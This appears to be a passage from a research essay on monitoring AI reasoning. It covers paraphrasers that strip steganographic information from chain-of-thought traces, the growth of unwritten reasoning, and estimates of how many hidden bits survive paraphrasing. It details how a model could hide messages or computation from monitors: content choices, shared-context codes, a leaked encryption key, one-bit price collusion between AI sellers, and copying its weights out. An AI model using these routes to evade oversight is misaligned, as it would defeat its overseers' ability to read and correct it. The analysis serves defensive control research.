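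The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In the March study, a small open model's control fell more than tenfold during this training. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text that other models have written. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the March result came from a model with 7 billion parameters trained only on mathematics. But developers can't count on further training to keep control low.

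Better control over its written reasoning could help a model hide information in two ways, and a paraphraser helps against only one of them. A model that can choose its words more precisely is closer to being able to use a code, which a paraphraser can damage. But if the model can simply leave out a revealing step, it doesn't need a code. The paraphraser works only with what is in the text, so it can't restore the missing step, and its rewrite will look as innocent as the original.

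### Reasoning that is never written down

A model may not need to write down a reasoning step at all. AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes.

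This is a large change from 2023, when neither dots nor extra length helped a model that had not written out its reasoning. But Lanham and colleagues saw an early sign of the change. On seven of their eight tasks, their largest model changed its answer after writing a trace less often than a model with 13 billion parameters did, meaning it more often had its answer before writing the trace.

The trend seems to come from general progress, so it would be hard to avoid. OpenAI linked unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lowering it is the main aim of the first stage of training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with unwritten reasoning. Every improvement in a base model would then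 also bring some ability to reason without writing.

Changes in a model's architecture can add to this. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before each token. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes the reporting about Astra's technique. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that it did not intend this.

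Unwritten reasoning never enters the text X in the chain from message to decoded message. The model carries it out between tokens, using internal numbers that the paraphraser neither reads nor changes. A perfect paraphraser could therefore remove every hidden bit from a trace and still leave the overseer unaware of 40 minutes' worth of mathematics.

Unwritten reasoning also weakens the paraphrase test. If a model can solve a problem without its trace, rewriting the trace won't lower its score, even if the trace is full of hidden information. A steady score used to be modest evidence that the wording hid nothing, but with a newer model it may only mean that the problem was too easy. The 2025 experiment avoided this because its model did so badly without a trace. To repeat it with GPT-6 Astra, researchers would need problems well beyond the 40-minute level, and stronger models will require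 even harder ones.

Very long tasks still give some protection, because a model can't do all of its planning between tokens and leaving things out becomes harder as the trace grows. According to 凤凰网, AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is difficult to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Long traces also have the most room for hidden information, so a paraphraser is most useful on tasks where models still have to write their reasoning down.

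## An estimate for a paraphraser that cleans model reasoning

Most of the experiments above measured texts of about a kilobyte (KB), but reasoning traces can be far longer. An overseer who wants to clean them needs an estimate for a whole trace. The estimate below is an original calculation based on published results and several assumptions.

Hidden information can get past a paraphraser in the meaning, which the paraphraser keeps, or in wording that it fails to change. The chain rule of information theory separates the two:

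I(M; Y | Q) ≤ H(S | Q) + I(M; Y | S, Q).

The first term on the right is the limit for a perfect paraphraser. The second is what the leftover wording tells a receiver who already knows the meaning. Both are hard to measure directly, so the estimate puts simpler quantities in their place:

hidden bits ≤ L · r + Σ log₂ K.

- L is the length of the trace in kilobytes.
- r is the wording rate, the number of hidden bits per KB that leftover wording can carry.
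- K is the number of acceptable options at one free choice of content, such as which method to use for a multiplication. The sum runs over every free choice that the paraphraser keeps as given.

If the choices depend on one another, the true total is lower, because dependence reduces entropy. If the paraphraser makes a choice afresh, that choice drops out of the sum.

For a 10 KB trace, a wording rate of 0.5 to 3 bits per KB gives 5 to 30 bits. Twenty free choices with four options each add 40 bits, so 45 to 70 hidden bits could survive in total. The table repeats the calculation for a short and a very long trace, assuming that the number of free choices is proportional to length.

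| Length of trace | Wording | Free choices | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.5–3 bits | 2 | 4 bits | 4.5–7 bits |
| 10 KB | 5–30 bits | 20 | 40 bits | 45–70 bits |
| 1 MB (1,000 KB) | 500–3,000 bits | 2,000 | 4,000 bits | 4,500–7,000 bits |

Unparaphrased text can hide about 6,500 bits per 10 KB if it has the entropy that Roger and Greenblatt measured in Llama2-7B-Chat's mathematics answers. By this estimate, paraphrasing removes about 99% of that capacity.

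### Measured and assumed inputs

The inequality is only as reliable as its values for r and K, and nobody has established upper limits for either. The top of the range, 3 bits per KB, comes from Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 tests of six schemes, and the bottom, 0.5, is a guess at how a better paraphraser would do. Both could be too low, since the stronger attacks on the PURA watermark left between 5 and 9 bits per KB, though most of those attacks used a small model from 2024. The estimate may also count some information twice. In one of the two schemes that got the most information past Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser, the models mostly turned the message into made-up acronyms or names, which are content as much as wording.

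The number of free choices and the number of options are both assumptions. Zhou and May (2026) made the closest measurement in *Conceptual Steganography*. They hid roughly 4 to 6 bits per trace in the content of four open models' reasoning, and misread between 0.2% and 27% of those bits after an ordinary paraphrase. The amount they hid is near the 4 bits that the table allows for the content of a 1 KB trace, but they used a single two-way choice at each step and did not look for the maximum.

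The next table changes one input at a time for the 10 KB trace.

| Change | Total | Basis for the new value |
|---|---|---|
| None (3 bits per KB, 20 choices, four options each) | 70 bits | |
| Wording rate of 0.5 bits per KB | 45 bits | Assumed |
| Wording rate of 9 bits per KB | 130 bits | Measured on a watermark |
| Two options per choice | 50 bits | Assumed |
| 16 options per choice | 110 bits | Assumed |
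| Five free choices | 40 bits | Assumed |
| 100 free choices | 230 bits | Assumed |
| Sender keeps to habits (one option 70% of the time, the others 10% each) | 57 bits | Assumed |

The number of free choices matters most and is the hardest input to estimate. Multiplying the number of options per choice by four adds 40 bits, while multiplying the number of choices by five adds 160. A long calculation with a set procedure may contain almost no free choices, while a plan for a research project may contain hundreds. An overseer could improve the estimate by having a trusted model list the alternatives at each step of real traces, but a weak model would miss some.

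### Rate and total

Roger and Greenblatt proposed applying the paraphraser at several points in a long trace. They argued that the model cannot use encoded reasoning if little enough hidden information survives each rewrite. This is a good argument about how fast a model can pass hidden information forward, but it does not limit how much accumulates.

Until the paraphraser rewrites its text, the model reads its own original words. If it writes 10 KB before the first rewrite, it can use up to 6,500 bits of hidden notes in that stretch. With a rewrite after every kilobyte, it never has more than about 650 bits of hidden notes in its original text, plus whatever survived earlier rewrites. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains why infrequent rewriting is much weaker. The model could do a lot of hidden reasoning and then state the result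 in plain language. The paraphraser would preserve the result, and would destroy the hidden steps only after the model had used them.

The total number of hidden bits that survive keeps growing as the trace gets longer, however often the paraphraser rewrites it. Suppose it rewrites a 1 MB trace in 1,000 segments of 1 KB, and 4.5 to 7 bits survive in each, as estimated. When the model writes the last segment, it can read the 999 before it, which together may hold about 4,500 to 7,000 bits. Using shorter segments does not change this total, because each holds proportionally fewer bits.

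Rewriting the whole trace again after each new segment, as Sheffield and colleagues describe, reduces the hidden information that survives in the wording. In the earlier example of 200 choices per kilobyte, one rewrite leaves 10% of the choices untouched and 1.4 bits of capacity. An independent second rewrite leaves 1% and about 0.014 bits. But choices of content survive every rewrite, so the larger term in the estimate stays the same. For a trace of 1,000 segments, this method also takes about 500 times as much rewriting as paraphrasing each segment once.

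An overseer can cap how much hidden information the model can read at once by deleting old segments. If the model sees only the last 10 KB, the estimate stays at 45 to 70 bits however long the task runs. The model also loses its honest earlier notes, unless a trusted model summarises them and decides what to include.

Frequent rewriting also prevents a language model from reusing the internal results it normally stores for text it has already processed. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to make the model much more expensive to run. Keeping the stored results would save money but give the model a second way around the paraphraser. Sheffield and colleagues would therefore reserve frequent paraphrasing for uses such as important security work. They would also sometimes read the original trace, because a paraphraser might cut something true and revealing that the model mentioned but did not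 need for its reasoning.

### How many bits matter

The US Department of Defense had to decide how much leakage to tolerate in its own computers. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard in 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993). The book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a leak rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could print it.

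Channel rates below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most applications. Removing slow channels could be very expensive because they were deeply embedded in the design of these systems. Where possible, administrators were supposed to be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 0.4 KB of text each second. At the rates in the estimate, its paraphrased trace could carry 1.8 to 2.8 hidden bits per second, which is slightly above the lower threshold and far below the upper one. But the lower threshold was a compromise with cost, and it suited an agency worried about leaks of whole classified files. A channel just below it would still leak a 128-bit encryption key in little more than two minutes.

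Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to judging a channel by its capacity alone. They imagined a channel that sends its first bit in one tick of a clock, its second in two ticks, its third in four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate falls to zero, which makes the capacity zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks without error. Another of their channels sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

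A paraphraser can fail in the same way. If it cleans a 1 MB trace perfectly except for one paragraph that lets 100 bits through, the average is only 0.1 bits per KB. An overseer who looked at the average would think the paraphraser was excellent.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a small message criterion. The system's operator specifies what it may leak by setting a message length in bits, a time and a fidelity, meaning how accurately the message arrives. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive data. *Capacity is the Wrong Paradigm* (Moskowitz, Chang and Newman, 2002) went further for steganography, proposing to judge a method by its "capability", which combines how much it can carry, how easily a monitor can detect it and how well it survives interference. By that standard, five bits that a monitor would miss are a greater threat than 70 that it would notice.

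Some hidden messages need only one bit to do harm. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a simulated market in which one AI seller used a private one-bit code in its messages to tell another whether to hold or lower its price. A monitor that read only the first seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. Denamganaï had given the agents the code, so the experiment does not show that agents would invent one. Rewording the messages changed the second seller's behaviour much more than that of an uninvolved agent in the same position, a difference of 0.59 out of a possible 1. Denamganaï also proved that this difference would be zero if the code lay entirely in the meaning and the paraphraser were ideal.

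Suppose an overseer applies the small message criterion and wants no receiver to read a random one-bit signal from a trace correctly more than 60% of the time. The whole trace may then reveal only about 0.03 bits of the signal. The estimate for 10 KB is at least 1,500 times higher. No realistic paraphraser will rule out a one-bit signal, because a single free choice between two options can carry one.

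**An encryption key.** At 3 bits per KB, the wording left over after paraphrasing can carry a 128-bit key in about 43 KB of text. If the content carries hidden bits too, the estimate falls to 18 to 28 KB. A partial key can be enough. A receiver who gets 88 of the 128 bits, which fit in about 29 KB at 3 bits per KB, has about a trillion keys left to try. A computer that tests a billion keys per second can try them all in 18 minutes.

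The key must also reach somebody outside who can read the cleaned trace. An agent with permission to send emails or upload files could send it much faster that way. The National Computer Security Center similarly saw no purpose in analysing covert channels on computers where programs could pass on a user's data through ordinary requests.

Paraphrasing is most effective against a hidden chain of calculation. A model processes each token through a fixed sequence of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes something. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a model skilled at steganography could in principle multiply that limit by the number of tokens, by storing each hidden result in the text and continuing from there.

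Suppose the hidden calculation has 20 intermediate results, each a number below 1,000. Each result takes about 10 bits, so all 20 take about 200. Unparaphrased text with 650 bits per KB could hold them in about a third of a kilobyte. If a paraphraser rewrites every kilobyte, storing them would take an estimated 29 to 44 KB, which makes hidden reasoning roughly a hundred times slower. Paraphrasing limits a calculation less when it has less to store. For example, tracking whether a coin shows heads or tails takes one bit per step, so a 10 KB paraphrased trace could support 45 to 70 steps.

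Paraphrasing gives less protection when a model can reason without writing. A model that can do mathematics in its head between tokens, at a level that would take a student 40 minutes, has fewer intermediate results to store, so each hidden bit that survives paraphrasing is more useful to it.

How often a model would need to hide something also matters. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that sabotages research papers. It has to think carefully about each paper and must sabotage many to do serious damage. An overseer could catch this by running some of the tasks with and without paraphrasing and comparing the results. Spot checks would probably miss a model that used hidden reasoning only once, to copy its own weights out of the company.

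### What raises the estimate, and what lowers it

Moskowitz and Kang calculated how much noise reduces a covert channel's capacity and how much it slows honest users. In their example, a database accepts an update only if all 15 users approve, so one user can signal to another by vetoing. If every user vetoes at random 20% of the time to hide such signals, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.03, but honest users need 28 attempts on average to get an update through. Paraphrasing similarly adds noise to everyone's text to disrupt a few messages, and each way of strengthening it has a drawback.

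The table lists the assumptions that a sender could exploit, the term of the estimate that each would raise, and the main countermeasure.

| What the sender relies on | Term it raises | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy over a long text | L | Shorter traces | Less room for honest reasoning |
| Content carried by meaning | The number of free choices | Random re-choice among acceptable options | The paraphraser has to find and check alternatives |
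| Material the paraphraser dare not alter | K for single items | Standard forms | Worse results where an unusual option is the right one |
| Context that sender and receiver share | r, and choices the paraphraser does not recognise | Regenerating the reasoning from the question | Loss of the stronger model's insights |
| Adaptation to a paraphraser that is part of training | r and K, compared with earlier tests | A stronger or retrained paraphraser | Repeated testing and a risk of collusion |

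Shortening a trace lowers both terms, but only up to a point. Zhou and May found that three of their models lost between 20 and 43 percentage points of accuracy when they had to answer without reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that a tighter length limit could encourage hiding, because packing more information into each token is more useful when a model has fewer tokens. They are unsure how convincing this is. If it is right, a shorter trace could have a higher rate.

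Redrawing the free choices at random reduces the largest term in the estimate. In the 10 KB example, redrawing all 20 choices removes all 40 bits. If the paraphraser overlooks a fifth of them, about 1.6 bits remain for a receiver who cannot tell which ones it overlooked, and 8 bits for one who can. Redrawing is difficult because, as with the random walk, a new choice can affect everything after it. For example, replacing a hypothesis could require redoing the research.

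A single item can carry more hidden information than the rest of the trace. Sheffield and colleagues consider a 20-digit number that does not clearly come from anything else in the text. It can carry 66 bits, nearly as much as the whole estimate for 10 KB, and a cautious paraphraser would copy it exactly. They suggest replacing it with a random number, which is safe only if the original has no purpose. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for a cryptographic program, which a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace. The choice of a 1,024-bit prime can carry about 1,000 bits. Roger and Greenblatt propose penalising a model that does not take its primes from a common cryptographic library, and enforcing coding standards that leave fewer optional choices. Such rules would reduce K for these items to the number of entries on an approved list.

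Information that depends on shared context is harder to count. The sender and receiver may have the same weights and have read the same earlier text, so a choice that looks arbitrary to the paraphraser could carry information between them. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model could in principle reason entirely in ordinary words with secret meanings, such as "good" for "bad", though they think a model is unlikely to stumble on a very sophisticated code of this kind. Regeneration avoids the problem because the trusted model never reads the trace. If it receives only the final answer to a question with five options, at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits can pass. But the trusted model has to be able to write the reasoning itself, and in Roger and Greenblatt's test regenerated reasoning scored worse than paraphrases.

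The problem in the last row of the table could make the measurements unreliable. Denamganaï cites experiments on algebra problems in which receivers still decoded one-bit signals more than 90% of the time after paraphrasing, because the senders had been optimised against paraphrasers. Roger and Greenblatt's figure assumes that the paraphraser is added after training, so a developer who puts one into the training loop would have to measure r again afterwards, preferably with a different paraphraser. Training on another model's traces could also require new measurements. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a model could learn steganography this way from a teacher with a greater capacity for unwritten reasoning, even if it would not have developed it alone.

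A paraphraser is much more effective when it is told what to look for. When Zhou and May told theirs which feature of the content carried the message, the share of misread bits on science questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 27% and 37%. By the formula for flipped bits, that reduces the surviving information from about 4 bits per trace to as little as 0.2 to 0.7. An overseer will rarely know the feature so precisely. A more capable paraphraser could notice more by itself, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that if it is a copy of the reasoning model, the two might collude.

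Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to turn private codewords into readable text without telling it the code. They rewarded it for reducing the gap between receiver and sentinel, and penalised it if its rewrite changed the receiver's answer. This paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, but a second one, trained without the reward for reducing the gap, did not. The first would have been rated a failure if judged by the number of surviving bits, even though the overseer could now read what the model had hidden.
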